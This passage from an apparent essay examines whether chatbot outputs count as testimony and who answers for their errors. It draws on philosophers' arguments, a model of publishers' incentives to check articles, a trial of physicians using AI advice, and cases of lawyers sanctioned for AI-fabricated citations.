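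Perhaps the company makes assertions through its chatbot instead. Philip Nickel, who proposed this proxy view in 2013, compares the machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks, but he makes the request and is responsible for it. Williams and Bayne doubt that the comparison applies to general chatbots, because no one at the company composed or approved the particular answer. They also report a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who reads from a script only conveys someone else's assertion, and a chatbot does more than that. A spokesman who chooses his own words makes his own assertions about what his employer thinks, so a chatbot in that role would need the capacities that the proxy view was meant to make unnecessary.

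The proxy view does work where an organisation has adopted the outputs in advance. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel's example is a police department whose system issues traffic fines. The department endorses whatever the system sends out, and a driver who disputes a fine takes it up with the department. The organisation is accountable in such cases because it decided to endorse the outputs, whether or not the system asserted anything.

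Williams and Bayne argue that there is a middle ground between asserting and not asserting. A toddler asked what she did today may answer "zoo!", but she has only part of what adult assertion requires. She may not fully understand the word, has little sense of what her listener knows, and does not care about her reputation for accuracy. Williams and Bayne call her a proto-asserter and put chatbots in the same broad category, though with different strengths. Chatbots can defend, explain and retract a claim, if imperfectly. There is also some evidence that they have states resembling beliefs. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in the internal activity of two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these directions made the models treat false statements as true.

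This is a fair challenge to the third step of the testimony gap argument, which needs a clear distinction between asserting and not asserting. It is less help to someone who has acted on a false answer. People don't rely on toddlers for medical advice, and when a toddler's words cause trouble, her parents deal with it. A chatbot that withdraws a claim when a user objects has done one thing an accountable author must do, but it cannot compensate the user or warn others who received the same answer.

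### Promises that nobody made

If chatbots seem to make claims and promises, somebody should be bound by them. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that often nobody is. He imagines Alexa 2.0, a home assistant that keeps learning about its owner after purchase. The manual warns that it will make mistakes for the first year or so. It tells its owner, who is in Amsterdam, that a film starts at eight, but that is the time in Hong Kong. It apologises and promises to be more careful. It also fails to turn the oven on at six and to buy a new product it had promised to order.

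Löhr accepts the proxy view for simple transactions. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon has broken its side of a contract. But he denies that Amazon told anyone when the film started, because Amazon sold a device that learns from its errors, and it can truthfully say that the device is working as described. He concludes that nobody answers to the owner for the false statement or the broken promise, and he calls this a speech act responsibility gap. It differs from the gap that a self-driving car might leave, because a fatal crash concerns the whole community, whereas a promise is owed to the person who received it. He thinks the gap remains even if some failures are mere accidents, because nobody can describe the conversation without words such as "promised" and "claimed", which imply that someone is bound.

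People must therefore either extend the notion of responsibility to cover chatbots or accept that chatbots do not speak, which would leave people without language to describe what chatbots do. Löhr finds the first option more attractive. He keeps the testimony gap argument's premise that assertion involves commitment but would revise its premise that nobody can hold a machine responsible.

The second option has fewer drawbacks than he suggests. People already talk about what a clock or a road sign "says" without holding the object responsible for it. Mallory (2023) argues that users engage in a kind of make-believe with chatbots and can still gain knowledge from it, much as they do from measuring devices. On that view, the apology from Alexa 2.0 belongs to a character, and nobody is mystified. The first option also gives the owner little, because a chatbot can apologize but cannot pay for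 the missed film.

Löhr's case against Amazon depends heavily on the device still being in its learning period. A company that offers the same finished model to millions of people cannot excuse a bad answer by saying it had not yet got to know the user. But he is right that a company's general liability for a defective product is different from giving a customer its word. A company that stood behind every answer would remove most of that difference. Few companies would want to go that far, but they could do it for specified subjects, such as their own prices and refund terms. Only the company can make answers on those subjects true, so a chatbot's offer of a refund is worthless unless the company commits to paying it, however accurate the chatbot has been on other questions.

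### Learning from a source that gives no word

Some philosophers accept that chatbots cannot assert things but deny that this makes their outputs useless as reasons. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, gives an unusual argument that chatbots cannot assert things. Good conversation is cooperative, and a cooperative speaker respects her listener, in the sense that the listener's goals shape what she says. Respect within a joint project calls for respect in return, since otherwise one party is free-riding. So if chatbots respected their users in this way, users would owe them respect. He thinks users owe them no such respect, and concludes that chatbots are not cooperative speakers and cannot give their word as people do. A reader who thinks that some AI systems may deserve moral consideration will not accept the premise that users owe chatbots no respect.

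Almotahari then asks how people learn anything from chatbots. One possibility he raises is that chatbots are like reliable clocks. He borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants, who tell people things, and indicators, from which people can work things out. This possibility is consistent with the first three steps of Sparrow and Flenady's argument but not with the fourth.

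Freiman also rejects the fourth step, but he proposes a new category, "AI-testimony". When a car's navigation system announces that a road is closed, the driver comes to believe it. Freiman thinks that calling this belief instrument-based ignores the fact that the information came in sentences. AI-testimony is output that expresses a proposition, that an AI generates and delivers without direct human involvement, and that strikes the user much as a person's words would. If the proposition is also true, the user gains knowledge. Freiman does not attribute intentions or responsibility to the system, and he leaves open how responsibility should be divided among the people behind it.

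The definition is too generous because it doesn't require the system to be reliable, so a chatbot that gets the right answer by luck would give its user knowledge. Its condition about resemblance also seems irrelevant. A humanlike voice may make people readier to believe a train time, but it doesn't make the time more likely to be right. Elizabeth Fricker, whom Freiman discusses, handles a similar case more simply. She calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony" but allows that a passenger who discovers that the voice is automated still has a good basis for believing the announcement.

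The question is harder in science, because researchers increasingly depend on AI systems that even their developers cannot fully understand. Koskinen regards this reliance as blind and holds that science depends on trust, because scientists cannot check everything their colleagues do. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists need not see inside a process to rely on it. They can test and validate it, check that its results are robust, look at its past successes and failures, and draw on expert knowledge. Koskinen agrees that scientists do this, but objects that the account replaces trust with reliance and leaves open who is responsible.

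One of Koskinen's examples shows how far testing can support the reliabilist's position. Tom Brown and colleagues printed a small, psychedelic-looking patch that made image classifiers label almost any photographed scene containing it as a toaster. The classifiers' good results on ordinary photographs had not revealed this flaw. Testing exposed it and can help to correct it, which supports Durán and Formanek. But a record of reliability holds only for conditions like those under which it was compiled. Koskinen also argues that testing cannot settle how research should trade off risks, such as missing a cancer and alarming a healthy patient, because an accuracy figure cannot show that the balance is right. People affected by the choice can reasonably want to know who made it and why.

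The same mixture of sound and overstated claims appears in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the blogger TsviBT about people who publish chatbot text as if they had written it. TsviBT mainly objects that such text leaves readers with nobody to engage. Readers want the writer to stake some reputation on a claim, so that they can credit or discount her next one, and they want to ask what she considered and rejected. They also want to trace claims to their origin, because two people's reports that Alice is dishonest are little better than one if both heard it from Eve. TsviBT holds that the objection would stand even if language models had minds, since the text would still not be the testimony of the person who posted it.

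*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes language models as inheriting "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". It predicts that training preserves general patterns of language more consistently than information about who said something and where. If that is right, a chatbot's answer may rest on a great deal of human testimony that a reader cannot trace back to the witnesses.

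A responsible speaker matters more for some claims than others. A comment below the essay contrasts two posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which holds that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The other collects Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If both posts turned out to be chatbot output, the number would still be useful because anyone could verify it, but the accounts would be worthless. Most sentences in a diet article fall between these two cases. A reader could check the advice about insulin against a clinical guideline, though few will, but "our dietitian has seen this work" depends completely on there being a dietitian.

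### How far to defer to a reliable machine

If reliability is enough to justify belief, a person who knows that a system's judgement is more reliable than her own has a reason to prefer it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers how far this reason extends. He agrees with Rico Hauswald that some systems can be epistemic authorities, meaning sources better placed than the user to find the truth on a subject. On Hauswald's account, an authority needs no beliefs and no intention to communicate.

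The most demanding view is that the user should let the system's output replace her own reasons altogether. Philosophers call this preemption, and the argument for it rests on track records. Suppose a system answers 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, a user answers 700 correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 320 questions, and the system will be right on 285 of these and the user on 35. If she always follows the system, she gets 95 per cent right, and if she always follows herself, she gets 70. If she backs herself in a quarter of the disagreements, picked at random, she gets only about 89.

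Lange objects that preemption leaves users unable to catch the cases in which the system is wrong. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself, and can usually reconstruct her reasons when asked. AI systems lack many of these warning signs, and their general success can persuade people that the systems have already considered everything. Lange proposes that users treat the output as one weighty reason among others. They should follow it by default, but reconsider when the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when they know something relevant that the system probably did not take into account.

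This is consistent with the arithmetic, because overriding the system helps only if the user can pick out some of the 35 questions on which she is right, and Lange's conditions are ways of spotting them. A woman who asks a chatbot about cutting carbohydrates, and then realises that she never mentioned her insulin, has good reason to doubt an answer that would otherwise deserve her confidence. But the conditions are hard for ordinary users to apply. Few know in which fields anyone has validated a general chatbot, or what errors the tests revealed. They have to learn this from developers and outside testers, so they still depend on someone's honesty, even if nobody vouches for the particular answer.

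Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, rejects Hauswald's proposal because something that cannot take responsibility or be accountable cannot be an epistemic authority. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert, and that a thing might combine features of a scientific instrument and an expert. Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "authority". A doctor has authority in the sense that she is more likely than her patient to be right, and also in the sense that she has a duty to account for her advice. An AI system can have the first kind of authority without the second, and Mizrahi's objection shows only that it lacks the second.

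### Three cases

Suppose someone finds an unmarked thermometer in a drawer. She tests it in melting ice and boiling water, checks it against a friend's over the following week, and then uses it to take her temperature. No one has vouched for it and she doesn't know who made it, but her belief that she has a fever is well founded. Reliabilists can readily accept this. Defenders of the assurance view can too, since Moran never claimed that evidence needs a speaker, and a reading is evidence in the way a photograph is. The case is a problem only for the strong claim that machine outputs give no reason for belief by themselves, unless her own tests count as vouching. If the thermometer later fails, she will be disappointed, but nobody will have wronged her.

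Suppose a chatbot runs on a server whose operator has vanished, and independent testers have found that it answers 98 per cent of questions about diet correctly. A user who knows this has strong reason to believe its answers, and on reliabilist grounds the missing operator makes no difference. A user who does not know the test results has less reason to believe the chatbot. In a similar example from Lackey, a man finds what seems to be an alien's diary, written in English, and believes what it says. His belief is not justified, even if every entry is accurate, because he knows nothing about the author or about how aliens use diaries. Someone who believes the chatbot only because it sounds confident is in much the same position.

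Unlike the thermometer's owner, most users could not test the chatbot themselves. They would be taking the word of the testers, who are people and can explain their methods and correct their figures. Sparrow and Flenady are largely right about such cases when they write, "We can only rely on machines insofar as we trust each other." But the testers have vouched for a rate of accuracy, not for any single answer. Two users in every hundred will get a wrong answer, and if the testers' figure was right, the testers have nothing to apologise for. And no one will update the chatbot when the guidelines change.

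The third case is the false article about insulin, signed by an editor who checked it and sincerely believed it. Her acceptance of responsibility is not enough to give readers a good reason to believe the article, since she could accept responsibility without knowing anything about diabetes. If she is wrong half the time, her signature is no better a guide than a coin toss, however sincere she is and however willing to answer for her mistakes. But if 98 per cent of the claims she signs are true, her readers have about as good a reason for their false belief as the unlucky users of the chatbot have for theirs.

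The editor owes her readers an explanation, a correction and perhaps compensation. If she says that she misread a line in a guideline, they can work out which of her other articles may contain the same mistake, so the explanation improves their beliefs as well as acknowledging the wrong. The chatbot's users can only lower their estimate of its accuracy slightly. They had a good reason to believe it, but a good reason for belief does not entitle them to an explanation or redress from anyone.

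Someone deciding what to eat while taking insulin should still put reliability first. If an incompetent editor publishes bad advice, the editor's willingness to apologise and pay compensation will not stop her blood sugar from falling, and a correction may reach her after she has acted on the advice.

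## How a publisher's exposure to blame affects accuracy

The prospect of having to print a correction may lead an editor to check an article before publishing it, even though the correction itself may come too late to help a reader. Whether the editor checks depends on how expensive checking is and how much an error would harm the publisher.

### When checking pays

Suppose that a fraction e0 of a website's articles contain a serious error if nobody checks them, and a smaller fraction e1 if an editor does. Checking one article costs c. If an error gets through, somebody traces it to the publisher with probability q, and the publisher then loses L in compensation, lost readers and staff time. An unchecked article therefore costs the publisher q × L × e0 on average, and a checked one costs c + q × L × e1. A publisher that cares only about money checks when

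q × L × (e0 − e1) > c

Suppose a €20 check (c) cuts the chance of an error in an article from 10% (e0) to 2% (e1), and each error traced to the publisher costs it €2,000 (L). If every error were traced, checking would save €2,000 × 0.08 = €160 per article. The saving falls in proportion to q, the share of errors traced, and equals the cost of the check at q = 12.5%. Below that, the publisher loses less money by not checking and paying for the errors that are traced to it. A publisher with only €100 to lose saves at most €8 by checking, so it never checks, however easy it is to find.

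| Publisher | q | L | Saving from a €20 check | Does it check? | Articles with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, much to lose | 5% | €2,000 | €8 | No | 10% |
| Identifiable, much to lose | 50% | €2,000 | €80 | Yes | 2% |
| Identifiable, little to lose | 50% | €100 | €4 | No | 10% |

Being identifiable raises q because readers can complain only to a publisher they can find. q also depends on the type of error. Someone whose name is misspelled in an article will complain the same day. A reader who follows an article's advice to cut carbohydrates, doesn't change her insulin dose and collapses may blame the dose or forget where she read the advice. A publisher that follows the rule will look hardest for the errors that readers notice, but some of the most harmful errors are hard to notice.

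Harm to the reader enters the rule only where it affects L, for example when courts award compensation. An error that costs readers €50,000 and the publisher nothing gives the publisher no financial reason to check.

### What a name tells a reader

A publisher can also reduce its losses by hiding its identity. With the figures above, an identifiable publisher with €2,000 at stake has an average cost of €40 per article, €20 for the check and €20 from errors the check misses. If it removes its name and contact details, q falls to 5%, it stops checking, and its expected loss is €10. Remaining identifiable therefore costs it €30 more per article, so it will do so only if being named brings in at least that much from readers.

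The same choice costs a publisher with €100 at stake far less. It expects to lose €5 on each unchecked article it publishes under a name, against 50 cents if it stays anonymous, so using a name is worthwhile once it brings in another €4.50 an article. If readers respond to a name regardless of what the publisher has at stake, the publishers with the least to lose will therefore be the quickest to use one. If four named sites in ten have €2,000 at stake and the other six have €100, articles on named sites contain an error 6.8% of the time on average. This is lower than the 10% on anonymous sites but well above the 2% that a reader might hope for.

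To judge how far a publisher's name vouches for accuracy, a reader has to consider what the publisher would lose by being wrong. A professional licence, a long record, and paying subscribers are reasonable evidence that it has something to lose. So is a page of past corrections, because it shows that complaints reach somebody who acts on them. A site's description of itself is poor evidence, since any site can call itself accurate. In a June 2026 post on Techdirt's *hallucinations* page, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that News-USA Today, which calls itself an independent publisher of accurate journalism, had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months.

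Having a lot to lose does not guarantee that a publisher checks its work either. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, June 2026) reported that a publication by KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, was full of AI-invented material. KPMG's reputation is worth far more than €2,000. Few people may look up the references in a consultancy report, so whoever prepared it may have thought they were unlikely to be caught. Or the person who skipped the check may have had much less at stake than the firm. The model does not account for this difference because it treats a publisher as a single decision-maker, which large organisations seldom are.

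### When drafts cost almost nothing

The cost of writing does not appear in the rule either, but cheap AI drafts affect checking indirectly by changing which articles are worth publishing. Suppose an article will earn €15 from advertising. If a writer charges €150, no publisher will commission it. If a model drafts it for a few cents, an anonymous site with €2,000 at stake can publish it unread, expect to lose €10 to complaints, and keep €5. Checking it would turn that profit into a €7 loss. Cheap drafting therefore makes some articles profitable, but only if they are published unchecked.

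Writers also used to do some of the checking as they wrote. Someone who had to explain insulin and carbohydrates from scratch would have opened a guideline to find out what to say. With a generated draft, opening the guideline is extra work that a publisher can skip.

A better model can make checking no longer worth its cost. Suppose that e0 falls to 1% and an editor still catches four errors in five, so that e1 is 0.2%. Even if the publisher were blamed for every error, checking would save a publisher with €2,000 at stake only €16 per article, and it would stop checking. Errors would then appear in 1% of its articles instead of 2%, so its readers would be better off. But they could no longer infer from the publisher's name that anyone had checked an article, and they would depend on the model's developer for its accuracy.

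### A trial of responsibility among physicians

Under the model's assumptions, people who stand to lose more check more, and their checks find errors. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested something close to this. They recruited licensed physicians in China, excluded nine who had failed attention checks, and analysed the results of 96, with 24 in each of four groups. Each physician worked through ten written cases, half easy and half difficult. For each case, the physician gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise theirs.

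Liu and Wu gave the control group no statement about responsibility. They told the second group that it was fully responsible for the diagnosis, and the third that it shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. The fourth group, which they call "dynamic", saw reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) |
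|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to +9.8) |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to +0.7) |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | +12.5 points (+4.3 to +20.7) |

Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility barely changed their accuracy, but the confidence interval is wide, so a gain of several points remains possible. Shared responsibility seems to have reduced accuracy, although the drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. There is clearer evidence that physicians in this group misjudged their own accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between their confidence and correctness was 0.38, compared with 0.15 in the control group and 0.04 in the dynamic group.

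The equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses at similar rates, and more often than the other two groups, but the equal group ended up less accurate than the control group and the dynamic group more accurate. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who shared responsibility left some of the thinking to the AI, but this is a guess because they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The physicians also knew which arrangement they were under, and the dynamic group's improvement was about one more correct case in ten. Reminders that work over ten cases may lose their effect when a doctor sees them every day.

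The trial is also an imperfect test of the model, because nobody could sue a participant over an imaginary patient. The statements changed what physicians read about responsibility but left q and L at zero. The dynamic reminders may have raised the return on checking. Disagreement between two fairly independent opinions is a sign that one of them is wrong, so checking those cases finds more errors than spreading the same effort evenly. The reminders do nothing about mistakes that the physician and the AI share, because when the two agreed, the physician went straight on to the next patient.

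An editor reading an AI draft gets no such warning, because she has not first written down her own view of the insulin question. A publisher could provide one by having her answer the few questions where an error could injure someone before she opens the draft. This would take more work than reading the draft through, but much less than researching the whole article again.

### When accountability improves judgement

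In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock published a review of decades of psychological research on accountability. Tetlock and Mellers draw on it in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence analysts. Accountability sometimes makes people better at judging probabilities and more willing to take contrary evidence seriously. At other times it makes them defensive, so that they put more money into failing projects or give weight to irrelevant details. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The forms that do are quite specialised. People must expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they do not know, and they must feel no pressure to justify what they have already said.

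Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, distinguished three responses to accountability. People who have not yet taken a position tend to move towards their audience's view if they know it, which takes little effort. If they do not know it, they have to anticipate objections from several directions, so they think more critically. People who have already committed to a position spend their effort defending it.

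*Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* describes an experiment in which participants read people's answers to a personality test and predicted how those people would behave. Participants who learned before reading the answers that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate, and more realistic about their accuracy, than those who did not have to justify anything. Participants who learned this only after reading the answers did no better than those who did not have to justify anything.

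For a publisher, this means telling an editor before she reads the draft that her name will go on the article. If she learns this afterwards, she has already read the text assuming it was probably fine. The findings also suggest why complaints are a poor way to improve a published article, since the person who signed it now has a position to defend. Liu and Wu's physicians committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's advice, and those with full responsibility revised less often than the equal and dynamic groups. That would fit this explanation, except that the control group, which had nothing special to defend, also revised less.

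Tetlock and Mellers raise a further difficulty, which the checking model leaves out. Pressure will not make an analyst better at reading ambiguous evidence, but it can change which mistakes she makes. An analyst who fears blame for missing a weapons programme will report more programmes that do not exist. Similarly, an editor who fears a lawsuit over insulin might cut all specific advice and tell readers to see their doctor. Her articles would then contain fewer false statements but also less useful information.

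They also compare holding people to account for results with holding them to account for their methods. Judging people by results encourages them to manipulate those results. When the food company Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose each year, managers shifted shipment dates and prepaid for services to keep earnings rising. A publisher that is penalized only when somebody traces an error is also accountable for results, and it can avoid penalties by hiding its contact details. Judging people by methods can lead them to complete the paperwork carefully while doing the work carelessly. A rule that an editor must sign every draft is accountability for methods, and it becomes a ritual when the editor signs forty drafts a day without reading them.

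### Lawyers who signed fabricated citations

Exposure to blame does not always make people careful when they use AI. A lawyer who signs a court filing is personally responsible for it, her opponent has every reason to look for mistakes, and anyone with access to court records can check whether a cited case exists. Yet in 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, and courts have since sanctioned many more lawyers for similar filings.

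Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Most of these involve people who represent themselves, so the total overstates how many lawyers are at fault. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 587 American entries that involved a lawyer and 885 that involved people representing themselves. There were four lawyer entries in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

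Lawyers' financial losses are often modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 entries, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. It also found 116 entries with a professional sanction, which may harm a lawyer much more than losing the money. Courts have been raising penalties because, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), lighter ones did not deter lawyers. A federal judge in New York ended one lawyer's case and then, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, ordered him to pay about $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

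Even a $3,000 penalty should have been enough to make lawyers check AI-generated citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports a test of several models on about 100 legal drafting tasks, in which researchers checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, invented 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations has about a 74% chance of containing at least one fake, if the errors occur independently. If the court notices half the time, a lawyer who doesn't check can expect to lose about $1,100, while looking up 20 cases to see whether they exist takes about an hour.

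The most likely explanation is that these lawyers did not know the error rate. The publisher in the model acts on the true error rate, e0, but real people act on what they believe it to be. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases and found that in many of them the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could produce false results. Companies had encouraged this mistake by advertising legal research tools as free of hallucinations, although a study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) had measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. A larger penalty has little effect on people who believe there is no chance of an error.

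Pfefferkorn also found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Lawyers at these firms have heavy caseloads and few colleagues to share the checking, so an hour is harder for them to spare. That supports the model, in which c matters as much as L. But the 90% figure may also reflect how common small firms are, and that large ones can catch errors before filing.

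The counts do not show that liability has failed, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked its output. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* puts the documented errors at roughly one for every 41,000 American cases filed since the start of 2023. That figure understates the risk of using AI, since many of those cases involved no AI and courts miss some fakes. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, the share that a detector flagged as containing AI-generated text rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. Some of the growth in fake citations must come from this wider use. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classes 64 of 100 British entries as people representing themselves and 18 as lawyers, and warns against reading the figures as rates. The larger number of people representing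 themselves does not show that professional liability keeps lawyers careful, because those people also have less access to legal databases.

Charlotin's counts fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. He told Robert that better models and tools were largely responsible, which would mean that most of the decline came from a lower e0 rather than from deterrence. Some of the decline may also reflect delays in adding cases. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, but subtracting the 2026 quarterly figures from the November 2026 total leaves more than 900 from earlier years, so Charlotin seems to have added many cases long after they were decided.

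Fake cases are also the easiest legal errors to catch. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) points out that AI's mistakes include arguments that quietly harm the client, and a client may never discover that a better argument existed. For these errors, q is close to zero, so the threat of sanctions gives a lawyer little reason to look for them.

Hicks's employer, the Free Law Project, builds free tools for checking citations against court records. Cheaper checking can lead publishers to check when liability alone does not. If the cost of a check in the first example falls from €20 to €2, checking is worthwhile for the publisher with €2,000 at stake once q exceeds 1.25%, and for the one with €100 at stake once q exceeds 25%. Software can confirm that a case exists more easily than it can judge whether the case supports the argument, so the saving is largest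 for citations to nonexistent cases, which courts already catch.

Lawyers' behavior after an error came to light fits Tetlock's findings about commitment. Colorado suspended one lawyer who found the problem before his hearing, kept quiet and then falsely blamed an intern. Another, according to Charlotin, blamed computer viruses. In a 2026 case that Vaquill quotes, a federal appeals court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. A smaller L for lawyers who admit their errors makes checking beforehand slightly less worthwhile, but it gives them a reason to correct errors they have already made.

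### Workslop

When someone skips checks, the next person often does them instead, so an error may never become public. Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues introduced the term "workslop" in 2025 for AI-generated work that looks competent but lacks the substance needed to move a task forward. The sender saves time, and the recipient has to interpret the document, correct it or start again.

*AI Workslop* (De Fine Licht, 2026) reports a representative survey of American desk workers in which 52.5% admitted sending AI output that they considered careless, poor or of little use. In the past month, 37.6% had received some, and they estimated that dealing with it took 3.3 hours a month. These figures rest on workers' own impressions, and recipients cannot always tell AI output from ordinary poor work. But software developers also complain that code now takes little effort to generate and a lot to review.

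Most workslop comes from a colleague the recipient knows, so the sender is easy to identify and q is high, but L is missing. Fortune (2025) quotes a project manager who received poor work from her supervisor, felt unable to complain, and redid it herself. She bore the consequences of the bad report, and her supervisor never learned of them.

The person who sends workslop may have had no time to do better. Harvard Business Review's *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (2026) attributes the problem to managers who tell staff to use AI without saying what for, and who overload their teams. De Fine Licht similarly assigns responsibility according to what each person controls. Managers set deadlines and decide what to reward, while workers decide how carefully to check what they pass on. When a worker takes the blame as a moral crumple zone, the manager's L stays low.

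Good presentation used to be some evidence of care, because a well-organised report took time to write. Models can now produce one without that work, and people can fake other signs of effort. One worker interviewed in *The Fabricated Front* (2026) edited AI-generated reports before sending them and added a grammatical error to make them look like a person's work. Another suspected that a colleague pasted requests straight into a chatbot, and so wrote them as if they were prompts. When recipients can no longer judge effort from the page, they have to check everything or trust the sender's track record.

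Unchecked articles do the same thing to the public on a larger scale. The €20 that the diet website saves would pay for less than an hour of an editor's time. If a thousand readers each spent five minutes comparing the article with a clinical guideline, they would spend 83 hours on a check that the editor could have done once. Most readers will not check, and will take the one-in-ten chance of a serious error without knowing it.

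## Sources trusted without a named author

Trust does not require an identifiable author. People all over the world rely on Wikipedia, though its articles have no bylines and most of its editors use pseudonyms. A reader who finds an error there can correct it for everyone who comes later, whereas a reader who compares a diet article with a clinical guideline learns something only for herself. The Economist does not name its writers either, and mathematicians now accept some proofs that no person wrote.

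### Wikipedia's open record

Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026) describes how Wikipedia runs on donations and largely volunteer labour and is hosted by a nonprofit, the Wikimedia Foundation. Suppose a pseudonymous editor adds the false sentence about insulin to an article on low-carbohydrate diets. The page's history keeps both versions, with the time of the edit and the name of the account. Under Wikipedia's rules, she should cite a published source, which readers can open. Editors who follow the page can see the change and restore the earlier version in seconds. If she puts the sentence back, the dispute moves to a public discussion page, where both sides have to give reasons. Anyone can also read everything else her account has contributed.

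A pseudonymous Wikipedia editor has no money at stake and can lose only her pseudonym's reputation, so she has little financial reason to check her work. Wikipedia makes up for this by making it easy for other people to correct mistakes. The accuracy of a page therefore depends less on who wrote it than on how many knowledgeable people are watching it.

In 2005 the journal Nature asked experts to review 42 pairs of science entries from Wikipedia and the Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which. They found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, and four serious errors in each. Britannica disputed the method. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Wikipedia Won Our Trust. Can We Use That Model Everywhere?* (2025) summarises the research as showing that Wikipedia is about as accurate as a traditional encyclopedia. That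 is probably fair on average for well-watched subjects, but it is weak evidence about the accuracy of an obscure page that only two people have edited.

Public trust has been high too. In a 2014 YouGov poll, 64% of British respondents trusted Wikipedia's authors to tell the truth, slightly more than the 61% who trusted BBC journalists, though 83% trusted Britannica's authors. People may be losing the habit of using Wikipedia. A critical UnHerd article cites the Wikimedia Foundation's own survey, in which every main reason for using the site, including fact-checking, had become less common in all regions. The survey measures use, however, and people may have turned to something more convenient without trusting Wikipedia any less. Areia, Burton and colleagues (2025) surveyed published authors for *Research citations building trust in Wikipedia* and found that attitudes to the site differed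 between those in the humanities and social sciences and those in science, technology and medicine.

Wikipedia's public edit history identifies accounts but not the people paying for the edits. Beutler Ink's *Is time running out for Wikipedia?* describes a 2026 investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism into the public relations firm Portland Communications. The Bureau reported that the firm and a subcontractor had covertly edited articles since at least the early 2010s, on subjects that included the Qatari government before the 2022 football World Cup. Editors can catch a false sentence by checking its source, but they will find it much harder to notice that a series of accurate, well-cited edits has tilted an article in a client's favour.

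### When the publication is the author

The Economist began publishing in 1843 and still publishes without bylines, in a single house voice, as Semafor's *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* reports. The Economist explains the practice partly as a tradition that other papers have abandoned. Unsigned articles began as a practical device rather than a mark of integrity. They let a writer adopt several voices and helped early newspapers look as if they had more staff than they did.

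An unsigned newspaper article still has an accountable author. A reader who wants to know the reason for a claim can write to the paper, which knows who wrote the article, and anyone the article defames can sue the publisher. But readers can't follow one journalist's record, so they have to judge the paper as a whole.

An experiment in Columbia Journalism Review suggests that readers do judge publications this way. Participants read the same article under different branding, and those who saw it in BuzzFeed's design trusted it less. The experiment varied the publication but not the reporter's name, so it cannot show how much a byline would add once readers know which paper they are reading. Testing that would require showing readers the same article from the same paper with and without a byline.

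Sometimes the paper vouches for a person whose name it withholds. The Economist (2026) said in its newsletter that its most popular guest essay of the year so far was one on Vladimir Putin's Russia by an unnamed "former senior official in the Russian government". It was also the first anonymous guest essay the section's editor had run in more than three years. The editor could question the official and confirm their career, but readers had to take the paper's word for that career and could not look for the official's motives.

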